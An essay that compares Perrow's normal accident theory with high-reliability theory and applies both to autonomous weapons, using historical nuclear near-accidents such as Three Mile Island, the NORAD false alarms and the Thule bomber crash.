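# Normal accident theory and tightly coupled military automation

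## The two theories of accidents in complex organisations

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organisations, explains why certain technologies keep having serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in full in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that the danger lies in a system's structure. If its parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads faster than the people in charge can make sense of it, then in his view a serious accident will eventually happen, however good the training and equipment. A rival school, high-reliability theory, began with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organisations with hazardous technology and very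 few accidents to find out what they were doing right.

Both theories began elsewhere, but they matter for autonomous weapons because armed forces are giving machines more of the work of finding, identifying and firing at targets, and a network of such machines would have many interacting parts and leave people very little time to intervene. The two schools would disagree about whether that makes accidents inevitable or only makes good organisation more important.

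### What happened at Three Mile Island

The reactor had two water circuits. High-pressure water in the primary circuit carried heat from the core to the secondary circuit, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course text on Perrow's book, closely follows his account of the accident.

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, perhaps a cupful of water leaked from the seals of the equipment that purified the secondary water. The moisture probably caused a false signal, which stopped two pumps in the secondary circuit. The turbine shut down, and heat stopped leaving the reactor. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but valves that a maintenance crew had left closed two days earlier blocked the flow. Two lights on the control panel could have alerted the operators, but a repair tag hung over one of them, and nobody noticed the closed valves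 for eight minutes.

Meanwhile the reactor shut itself down by dropping control rods into the core, which ended the chain reaction. Fission products go on decaying and giving off heat for days, however, and as the National Academies' *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* explains, nobody can turn this decay heat off, so an idle reactor still needs enough water and pressure to cool it. The rising pressure had also opened a relief valve on the primary circuit. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. The panel indicated that it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

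All of this took thirteen seconds. The valve then stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons, about a third of the coolant.

The operators then made things worse by following procedure. High-pressure pumps had begun forcing cold water into the core, and the operators saw the water level climbing in the pressurizer, a surge tank that cushions the primary circuit against shocks. A completely full pressurizer can't absorb shocks, and pipes may burst. The operators had been trained to prevent that, so they cut the injection back to about half. No instrument measured the water level in the core. Perrow describes these events in a 1981 article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, and adds that so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and that the computer printout fell an hour and a half behind events.

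The operators missed other clues too. About 32 minutes in, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, sensors showed that water leaving the core was hotter than 700°F, the top of their range, but the operators assumed the instruments had failed. Six minutes later they switched off the pumps that were draining the reactor building without asking where so much water was coming from. More than half the core melted. Hydrogen from the damaged core later exploded inside the containment building, reaching half the pressure the building was designed to withstand. Nobody died. Paul Scharre's 2016 study for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, puts the cost of the clean-up at $1 billion.

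### What makes an accident "normal"

Perrow counted four failures: the secondary cooling, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. In his later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he points out that three of the four had happened before, and that the staff would have coped easily with any of them alone. The harm came from the combination, and from this he inferred two properties of the plant.

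He called the first interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Perrow (1999), in the later edition of *Normal Accidents*, illustrates it with a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck gashed the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, grew thinner in the heat, reached the seal around a shaft and leaked through it into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The tank affected the engine room only because the two were close together, not because anyone had designed a connection between them. Shared components, feedback loops and readings that operators must infer from indirect signs produce the same kind of surprise. Perrow calls the opposite kind of interaction linear. It follows the planned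 sequence or is at least plain to see, as when a crane drops its load on a boiler. Even very complex systems consist mostly of linear interactions. The *Book Review* puts the linear share at something like 90 per cent in complex systems and 99 per cent in linear ones.

The second property is tight coupling, meaning the absence of slack. One step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time and few means to intervene. According to Perrow, tightly coupled systems have processes that cannot wait, sequences that cannot change, a single route to the result, and no spare supplies, equipment or people beyond those the designers provided. At Three Mile Island, the manufacturer's design meant the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, where other designs allowed fifteen or thirty. The manufacturer had a commercial reason for this design, which let the reactor keep running when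 the turbine stopped.

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, in a system too tightly coupled to absorb them. Perrow uses "normal" to describe the system, not how often such accidents happen. As he puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In a component failure accident, by contrast, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence that the designers had anticipated. The standard example is a dam that gives way, which may be impossible to stop, though people can understand what is happening.

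Component failures are far more common than system accidents. American nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year when Perrow wrote his book. He estimated that a tenth of these described accidents, and that 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents, or fifteen to thirty a year, nearly all of them harmless. In *Accidents, Normal*, he concludes that the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not truly system accidents, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

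Writers on weapons have not always used "normal accident" this narrowly. Scharre includes *Challenger* among his examples, and he explains the inevitability of normal accidents partly by arguing that an event with a tiny probability becomes almost certain after enough trials. That is true, but it applies equally to simple failures such as a burst tyre. Perrow thinks normal accidents are inevitable because the dangerous combinations of failures are too many and too strange for anyone to list beforehand, so no one can design against them all or even estimate their probability with confidence. Using the term broadly makes the theory hard to test, because it then fits almost any disaster in an advanced technology.

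Even Three Mile Island is a disputed example. An article from the American Nuclear Society traces the accident to two relatively minor omissions in the manufacturer's safety design and analysis, made more than ten years earlier, and holds that correcting either one would have prevented it. There were also warnings before the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection. They avoided a similar accident because the reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, had described most of the sequence in a report that reached both the regulator and the manufacturer.

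Perrow reports all of this himself, but argues that such warnings stand out from thousands of other reports only afterwards, and that the experts had real grounds for hesitating. The new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the industry moved back towards the old ones. His argument is persuasive about the operators on the night but less so about the manufacturer. If one engineer predicted the accident and another plant had already been through nearly the same events, then "unforeseen" can only mean unforeseen by the people designing and running this plant. That is a weaker claim than it first appears, and it leaves room for the reply that a better organisation would have listened to the warnings.

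### The chart and the dilemma of authority

Perrow plotted systems on a chart with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. Nuclear and chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and he expects system accidents in them. Dams are tightly coupled but linear. Universities and research firms are complex but loosely coupled. Odd things happen in them constantly, but someone can find a substitute lecturer or reverse a bad decision. The post office and motor-vehicle agencies are linear and loosely coupled. Perrow's general list of complex, tightly coupled systems includes weapon systems, and the chart has entries for military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents.

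A system's position on the chart can change. According to Perrow, air traffic control became safer when separation rules and narrow routes made aircraft less likely to affect one another. He therefore argues that where the potential for catastrophe is great enough, a society should redesign the system to be simpler and more loosely coupled, shrink it, or give it up.

*Accidents, Normal* describes an organisational problem for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only people at the top of the organisation have a view of the whole. Complexity calls for local discretion, because only the people close to the equipment can work out what an unusual combination of small faults is doing. Perrow doubts that an organisation can fully provide both. Three Mile Island illustrates both sides of the problem.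 The operators uncovered the core by obeying a rule written for a different accident. A newcomer who arrived about two hours later had the insight that saved the rest of the core, but much of it had already melted. Perrow found that risky organisations tended to centralise too much, though he accepted that immediate, centralised responses had advantages.

Perrow has since qualified his theory. Many computers failed when the date changed to 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, which he took as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had supposed. He suggested that the theory best suits single, hard-wired systems. A loose web with many alternative paths might survive the loss of some of them. A network of weapons could resemble either, depending on its design.

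### The high-reliability reply

The Berkeley group included the political scientists Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin and the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts. They agreed with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling can produce system accidents, but disputed that organisations are helpless against them. Their evidence came from field studies, most famously aboard American aircraft carriers. Roberts proposed a rough test by which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

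The essay *High reliability organizations*, from the blog Understanding Society, sets out the school's claims as the political scientist Scott Sagan summarised them before testing both theories on the record of American nuclear forces. In this account, leaders put the avoidance of serious failure first and make sure everyone knows it. The organisation has independent channels for communicating, deciding and acting, so that if one fails the others still work. It recruits and trains people into a culture of safety and keeps them in practice. It learns from accidents and near-misses, and uses simulation to imagine failures that have not happened yet. Sagan says the underlying belief is that a well-designed organisation can be considerably more rational than the individuals in it.

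The school answers the dilemma of authority by arguing that authority can move. The hierarchy gives the orders in routine work, but when something goes wrong, decisions pass to whoever understands the problem best, whatever their rank, and return to the hierarchy afterwards. The organisational theorist Karl Weick and his co-author Kathleen Sutcliffe made this "deference to expertise" one of five principles. The others are attention to weak signals of failure, reluctance to simplify, closeness to actual operations, and commitment to resilience. If people can learn to switch, an organisation can alternate between central control and local discretion. But the switch takes time and requires a knowledgeable person within reach of the controls, and during the first thirteen seconds of the Three Mile Island accident there was no one to defer to.

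The two schools disagree more sharply about redundancy. High-reliability theorists consider it a main source of safety. Perrow thinks it is necessary but also causes trouble, because every backup adds parts that can interact. His example is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where a piece of sheet metal was installed as a safety device because an advisory committee insisted on it. The piece, which was missing from the blueprints, tore loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

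### What would count for or against each theory

The theories overlap a good deal. Perrow accepts that greater effort reduces failures, and high-reliability theorists do not promise perfection. The two sides disagree about the risk that remains after an organisation has done all it can.

| Where to look | If Perrow is right | If the high-reliability school is right |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run organisations | Serious accidents and close calls happen there too | They have far fewer than badly run ones with similar technology |
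| Causes of accidents | Small faults in separate parts, meeting unexpectedly | Lapses in training, priorities or communication |
| Backups and safety devices | Some of them start the trouble or hide it | They catch most of the trouble |
| Near-misses | Luck often made the difference | Trained practice usually made the difference |
| The record over time | Each repair leaves other combinations in place | The rate falls as the organisation learns |

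Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow's gives no date or rate for accidents, so a long quiet period never disproves it. In 1981 he did count at least sixteen serious accidents or near-accidents in American nuclear power and forecast about sixteen more in the next five years, but including near-accidents made the forecast hard to score. High-reliability theorists can respond to any accident by saying that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. The most useful evidence is therefore the kind that neither side can explain away. A detailed record of near-misses in an organisation that both sides would call well run is better for this than a count of disasters, because it shows what stopped each near-miss from becoming an accident.

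### Autonomous weapons and unintended engagements

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. People write the criteria beforehand but don't choose the particular target. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a munition that can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for enemy radars, and dives into one it finds. He compares it with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that could carry the same seeker and software but flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator already has in mind.

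The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons defined an unintended engagement as, essentially, the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Suppose the shared software mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy one. The HARM can hit the civilian radar only if it lies within the missile's narrow view during a short flight, and the operator can decline to fire another. The Harpy can search a whole district for hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. In Perrow's terms, the Harpy's engagement is more tightly coupled, because there is no slack between the error and its consequence, but it is not necessarily more complex. If a single Harpy hits the wrong radar because of one known weakness in its seeker, that is a component failure. The case for a normal accident has to be based on how the weapon interacts with other systems,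 its surroundings and its operators.

The Harpy can strike only once. Scharre is more concerned about a reusable armed drone with the same flaw, which could go on attacking until it ran out of ammunition, and about many identical machines making the same error together. He sees the variation in human error from person to person as a protection.

### The kinds of evidence

No public record describes a large network of autonomous weapons operating over many years, so the evidence on either side is mostly indirect.

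Declassified archives on nuclear weapons come closest to the record of near-misses needed to settle the dispute, but they contain only what officials wrote down and later released. Judging that an event nearly became a disaster always means guessing what would have happened next. Accident investigations supply the most technical detail, but Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators often have an interest in blaming the operator, and that they seldom visit plants where the same conditions were present and nothing happened.

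The mathematics of testing and redundancy can show how little a given number of successful trials proves, but the results depend on assumptions, above all that failures are independent and that test conditions resemble those of war. Field studies show how people catch errors before they grow, though researchers have visited only a few organisations, chosen because their records were already good. Military plans show how tightly commanders want to link sensors to weapons, but give little evidence of whether the equipment will perform as the plans assume. Recent incidents involve the actual technology, but they are few, and the first accounts usually come from governments or manufacturers with interests to protect.

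## What the archives show about near-accidents with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the near-accidents of American nuclear forces. The United States had by then handled tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without an accidental nuclear explosion, and Sagan noted that this record had led scholars, officials and the public to trust the weapons.

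Sagan chose to study US nuclear forces because they were a case that should have favoured the high-reliability school. The forces had plenty of money and many layers of backup. They recruited disciplined people, kept them apart from civilian life and drilled them constantly, and every commander knew how serious an accident would be. Finding dangerous near-accidents even there would be strong evidence against the school, whereas finding them at a badly run chemical plant would prove little.

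Sagan had no disasters to count, so he had to compare the theories using lesser events. He searched formerly classified archives to find out whether backups had caught faults or caused them, whether safety had come before readiness and budgets, and whether officers had learned from their close calls or hidden them.

### October 1962

Late on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles to take off. Commanders had told the pilots to expect no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. The aircraft were already moving when staff at Duluth explained the mistake,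 and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Three days later, shortly before nine in the morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile from Cuba that would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. The radar had only just begun watching Cuba. Its crew was running a test tape that simulated a Cuban launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for an attack. Other radars covering the same area should have provided a check but were not working at the time, and the office that normally warned of passing satellites had been given other duties. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, could do little in the time available except wait, and 9.02 passed without an explosion.

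For many years almost nobody outside the military knew of such episodes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which cites Sagan's book as its source on them. The archive, a research institute at George Washington University, publishes declassified papers. Four of the documents in this collection came from Sagan's files.

All the faults were trivial, and most came from measures the forces had taken to make themselves safer in the crisis. They had linked the alarms, turned a radar towards Cuba and given staff new work, and nobody had tried these arrangements together before. Both incidents fit Perrow's definition well, but they ended differently. A person intervened at Volk Field with seconds to spare, while the uncertainty at Moorestown ended as time passed, with little help from any safeguard.

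### The bomber over Thule

Soviet missiles aimed at North America would have flown over Greenland, so the United States kept a large warning radar at Thule, on the island's north-west coast. If the radar went silent, commanders would need to know whether it had broken down or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, therefore kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling above the base to check. Nukestrat's *Denmark's Thulegate* dates the armed flights over Greenland from July 1961 to January 1968.

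On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire. A crew member had stowed foam cushions near a heating vent, and when the crew turned up the heat, hot air from the engines set them alight. Smoke filled the cabin, the power failed, and the crew bailed out while the aircraft flew on without them. It crashed on the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion. Six of the seven men survived. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, in its official history of American foreign relations, calls the flight "a routine mission". *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's* (2026) gives the mission's secret code name, Hard Head, and describes how the crew watched the radar from 35,000 feet.

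Sagan considered what commanders would have seen if the abandoned bomber had crashed into the radar. The bomber was the radar's backup, assigned to explain any loss of contact with it, so the crash would have silenced both at once. If a bomb had also produced a nuclear explosion, detectors near the base would have reported it, and every channel would have falsely confirmed a Soviet strike.

How alarming this is depends on whether the crash could have caused a nuclear detonation. Fire and impact set off the conventional explosives in four bombs without producing a nuclear yield, which is some evidence that the weapons' design would have prevented the worst version. But the milder version could have happened if the aircraft had crashed somewhere else, and no safeguard controlled where it fell. SAC could have avoided the problem by sending an unarmed aircraft or keeping it further away.

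Newer releases add more about the aftermath than about this argument. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) covers the plutonium on the ice and the political crisis in Denmark, whose government had a public policy against nuclear weapons on its territory. But the Archive confirms in a photograph caption that the bomber was secretly monitoring the radar.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

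By the end of the 1970s, NORAD processed its warnings on a network of computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. The auditors attributed the system's delays and shortcomings to fragmented management and to an order that NORAD use standard military computers, which were poorly suited to the work.

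On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack running as a software test appeared on the live warning display. The same missiles appeared at once on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

Newspapers reported that somebody had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this account. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. The test software was meant to be running, but it crossed into the live display, and nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier recognised the danger and asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the incident, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

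Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, recounted in his memoirs what the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him about a false alarm. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memory, and a call at that hour would fit the alarm of June 1980 at least as well.

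The alarm ended because some satellites and radars sent their data straight to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers, and those direct lines showed nothing. In an explanation to President Carter, attached to Odom's covering note *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds. He added that a conference judged the attack false in under six minutes and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level.

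Other accounts disagree. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says American bombers and missiles went on full alert. A headline over another National Security Archive release says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. NORAD's own briefers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, which fits Brown's version better. However, Brown and the briefers all had reason to play the incident down. Even with the documents, historians cannot say with confidence how close the incident came to disaster.

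### The 46-cent chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a dummy message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Early on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a false alert that began at about 2.26 a.m., when SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC called NORAD, where officers had seen no launches and could not tell what their own equipment was sending out. SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so crews ran to their aircraft and started the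 engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the attacks displayed differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, a telephone meeting of senior commanders, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, calling the conference also triggered an order for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to get ready, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

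On 6 June NORAD ran the system as it had on the 3rd to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) states that officials kept the second alarm below the level of a threat conference. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false ‘alert’* reported that each alert lasted three minutes. The following month Brown told Carter that engineers could no longer make the suspect chip fail, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

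Chip failures are common, but this one mattered because the message used to test the line looked like a real warning, no program compared outgoing messages with the data behind them, and NORAD could not see its own output. Officials tended to blame the chip, though NORAD later changed all three. SAC also changed its instructions so that, in most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending out the crews.

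### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm by lining up with a satellite's sensors in a way the designers had not allowed for. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes before he needed to report to his superiors. He distrusted the new system, ground radar had not yet detected any missiles, and he thought a real attack would begin with hundreds of them. He reported a malfunction, though he later admitted that he had not been sure.

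Petrov had less evidence than the Americans did in 1979. They could compare two kinds of sensor within a minute, while he had to rely mostly on his own sense of what was plausible. A different officer on that shift might have passed the warning to his superiors, though several people would still have had to act on it before any missile was launched.

In the same decade the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an American strike killed the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets once certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with political and military leaders. The rockets would then transmit the firing order to the missiles in their silos. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that a launch under those conditions depended on so few people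 and so much automation.

### What Sagan concluded

Sagan drew three conclusions in his conference abstract, also called *Limits of safety*. First, nuclear organisations are so complex that adding redundant safety devices often produces hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts. Second, they are so tightly coupled that when one system fails, others quickly fail too. Third, their members have parochial interests, such as careers and budgets, which limit what anyone learns from accidents and near-accidents. He expected states with new nuclear forces to run even greater risks.

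Sagan's first conclusion has the best support. The bomber at Thule was a backup, and in June 1980 the false warnings travelled in a message sent only to show that the lines worked. In November 1979 three command posts saw the same attack, but this was not independent confirmation because all three were seeing NORAD's display. Redundancy also worked in these episodes, because infrared satellites and radars detect missiles by different physical effects and their direct lines bypassed the computers that had failed. Sagan's evidence against backups is strong when they share a hidden connection and much weaker when they are separate.

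The second conclusion is right about the early stages of an alarm. Fighters, bomber crews and command aircraft all reacted within minutes, some of them after the reason had gone. But the reaction never spread from the warning system to the weapons. Hart and Goldwater stressed that sending crews to their aircraft was meant to protect the bombers, and that senior civilian and military leaders controlled many further steps before an attack. Blair thought some of this safety margin was disappearing, because in the late 1970s American war plans had added the option of launching missiles while an enemy attack was still on its way. He believed this weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

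The evidence that NORAD learned from its false alerts is mixed. Brown assured Carter in November 1979 that such an incident could not recur, and in March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Three more false alerts came in May and June. But these had a different cause, and NORAD launched no fighters in June, so it had learned something from November. According to the summary of GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO's auditors testified in 1985 that the false events had still not stopped. Their persistence favours Perrow, though a high-reliability theorist could reply that the later events did not lead to comparable alerts.

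### The replies

Brown had defended the system years before Sagan wrote, telling Carter that it "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater agreed that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people had recognised the machines' errors, and they denied that the country had come anywhere near nuclear war. But GAO's auditors wrote in 1981 that the same false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. In 1985 testimony, GAO said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

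Sagan answered that the outcome depended on circumstances that the safeguards did not control. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. He also thought that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system, and that officials blamed cheap chips and careless operators to avoid admitting it. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one included part of North America. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) gives the area as Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when NORAD had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. If the chip had failed that night, the real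 launches would have appeared to support the false warnings.

Members of the Berkeley group objected to how Sagan's book portrayed them. In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange on the book. In his contribution, "A Strawman Speaks Up", Todd La Porte argued that the group had set out to describe how a few organisations kept failures rare, and had never claimed that good design could abolish accidents. He and Gene Rochlin saw the group's research and normal accident theory as complementary. Perrow welcomed the book and credited Sagan with giving power and group interests more weight than he himself had. The sociologist Lee Clarke had already sided with Sagan in a 1993 review.

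La Porte's objection is reasonable, because near-accidents cannot refute a theory that never ruled them out. But if high-reliability research only describes what some careful organisations do, nobody can cite it as a reason to expect that a new and dangerous system will be safe when a careful organisation runs it. The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) raised a related doubt in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing that the school's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

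For autonomous weapons, how these alarms ended matters as much as how they began. In 1979 and 1980 the officers had a second source of data that the fault had not affected, some minutes to compare it with the first, and a procedure with several decisions still to come. A network of weapons that took its targets from one shared picture and fired within seconds would have none of these. Its designers could restore some of them, for example by giving each weapon an independent sensor or requiring a second confirmation, but they would have to give up some of the speed that makes the network attractive.

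### The longer list

Later collections have added cases. *Too Close for Comfort*, published in 2014 by the London institute Chatham House, examined thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 and found that individual judgement, sometimes in breach of orders, had repeatedly prevented nuclear use. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) centres on an accident in September 1980 at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. Sagan reviewed the book in *The American Scholar* under the title "On the Brink".

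A repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced the missile's skin, and fuel sprayed out. The local commander wanted to open the silo hatch to let the vapour escape. Senior officers at SAC headquarters overruled him because they feared that an explosion would then throw the warhead out of the open silo. Two mechanics went in instead. One of them switched on a fan, a spark from it ignited the vapour, and the explosion blew through the closed nine-ton hatch. The warhead landed 200 yards away without detonating. The mechanic who had switched on the fan died. The Air Force said that nobody had ordered him to switch it on, but his partner disputed this.

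The dropped socket looks more like a component failure than a system accident by Perrow's strict definition, since a hole in a fuel tank has obvious consequences. But the argument over the hatch is a clear case of his dilemma of authority. People at the silo were worried about the vapour and those at headquarters about the warhead, so each group had a sensible reason for the action it preferred.

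Archival releases continue to reveal incidents. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published records of an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Odom took the call and told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### From near-misses to probability

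The Union of Concerned Scientists draws the usual lesson from such lists, which is that false alarms are common, so sooner or later one will come at a bad moment or in a bad combination and somebody will believe it. Frequent false alarms do make such a mistake more likely, but the argument gives no rate, and one is hard to estimate from the surviving numbers.

Hart and Goldwater counted the formal conferences that the warning centres held in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980. There were 3,703 routine ones and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Four times officers went further and called a threat assessment conference. By the end of that period, nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, the last stage, which brings in the president. The four outcomes are compatible with a safeguard that almost never fails and with one that fails half the time. If every threat assessment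 conference had a fixed chance *p* of going on to the last stage by mistake, the chance of all four stopping short would be (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5 per cent only when *p* reaches about 53 per cent.

The years without an accidental nuclear war are a larger sample, but they also put only a loose limit on the risk. In 1960, a radar in Greenland produced a false missile warning when it picked up echoes from the moon. If the annual chance of an accidental war had been 4.4 per cent ever since, the world would still have had about one chance in twenty of reaching 2026 without one. Sixty-six years without such a war are good evidence against an annual risk of 10 per cent, but are little help in determining whether the risk is 1 per cent or one in a million.

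Near-misses are more common than accidents, but they narrow the range of risk estimates less than their number suggests, because each one raises the estimates of both how often trouble starts and how often safeguards stop it. The risk is the frequency of trouble multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail, so the same incident can make both an optimist and a pessimist more confident. Details of what stopped the alarm help to decide between them. The random twos on warning displays in June 1980 were easy to dismiss because they made no sense, so they are weak evidence of how officers would treat a convincing false attack. The November 1979 incident is better evidence, because officers rejected a simulated attack that was designed to be realistic.

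The calculation also wrongly assumes that all alarms are much alike. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in peacetime, but in October 1962 forces were on high alert and people expected war, which made a false warning both more likely and easier to believe. Most of the danger may lie in a few weeks like those, and averaging over all years hides this.

Any count of near-accidents is unreliable. NORAD officials told Senators Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but the command had kept no record of such events before June 1980. Soviet records are even thinner. Historians also tend to find the dramatic cases and overlook the routine ones in which a clerk noticed an error and corrected it. Those routine cases would support the high-reliability school. The archives can also understate the danger, because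 a false alarm that led to full-scale nuclear war might have left no archive and nobody to read it. Any surviving record of near-misses will therefore consist of cases in which something worked or somebody was lucky, however likely war was at the time.

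## Weapons that must always fire on order and never otherwise

Designers of nuclear weapons had to make them work whenever the president ordered their use and never go off at any other time. A safeguard against one failure often makes the other more likely. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a government can't settle for weapons that sometimes fail to fire, because if an adversary learns that an ordered launch might not happen, deterrence weakens and the adversary may take more risks.

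*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a post by the blogger Milan, quotes Sagan applying Feaver's "always/never" phrase to the American commands. Politicians wanted the commands ready to strike Soviet targets at any hour, even after a nuclear attack, and also wanted no serious accidents. Sagan thought the commands had been "asked to do the impossible". He concluded that they had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he did not blame incompetence.

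### From removable cores to sealed bombs

Crews kept the nuclear material for the first American bombs apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, which made the bombs slow to prepare but avoided most of the dilemma. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of American nuclear weapons, counts more than thirty accidents and lesser incidents between 1951 and 1960. The early ones could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the core was not in place.

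In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon. This made bombs quicker to use, but safety now depended on switches that kept electric power away from the detonators. Many of these switches ran on a small motor that turned when the aircraft supplied 28 volts. In an accident, a loose wire or a short circuit could supply the same voltage.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958 calling the risk of an accidental detonation with the new design a "negligible factor". A 1959 Sandia study, however, described safety as "playing percentages", because a perfectly safe weapon would not be ready enough to be useful.

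### Goldsboro

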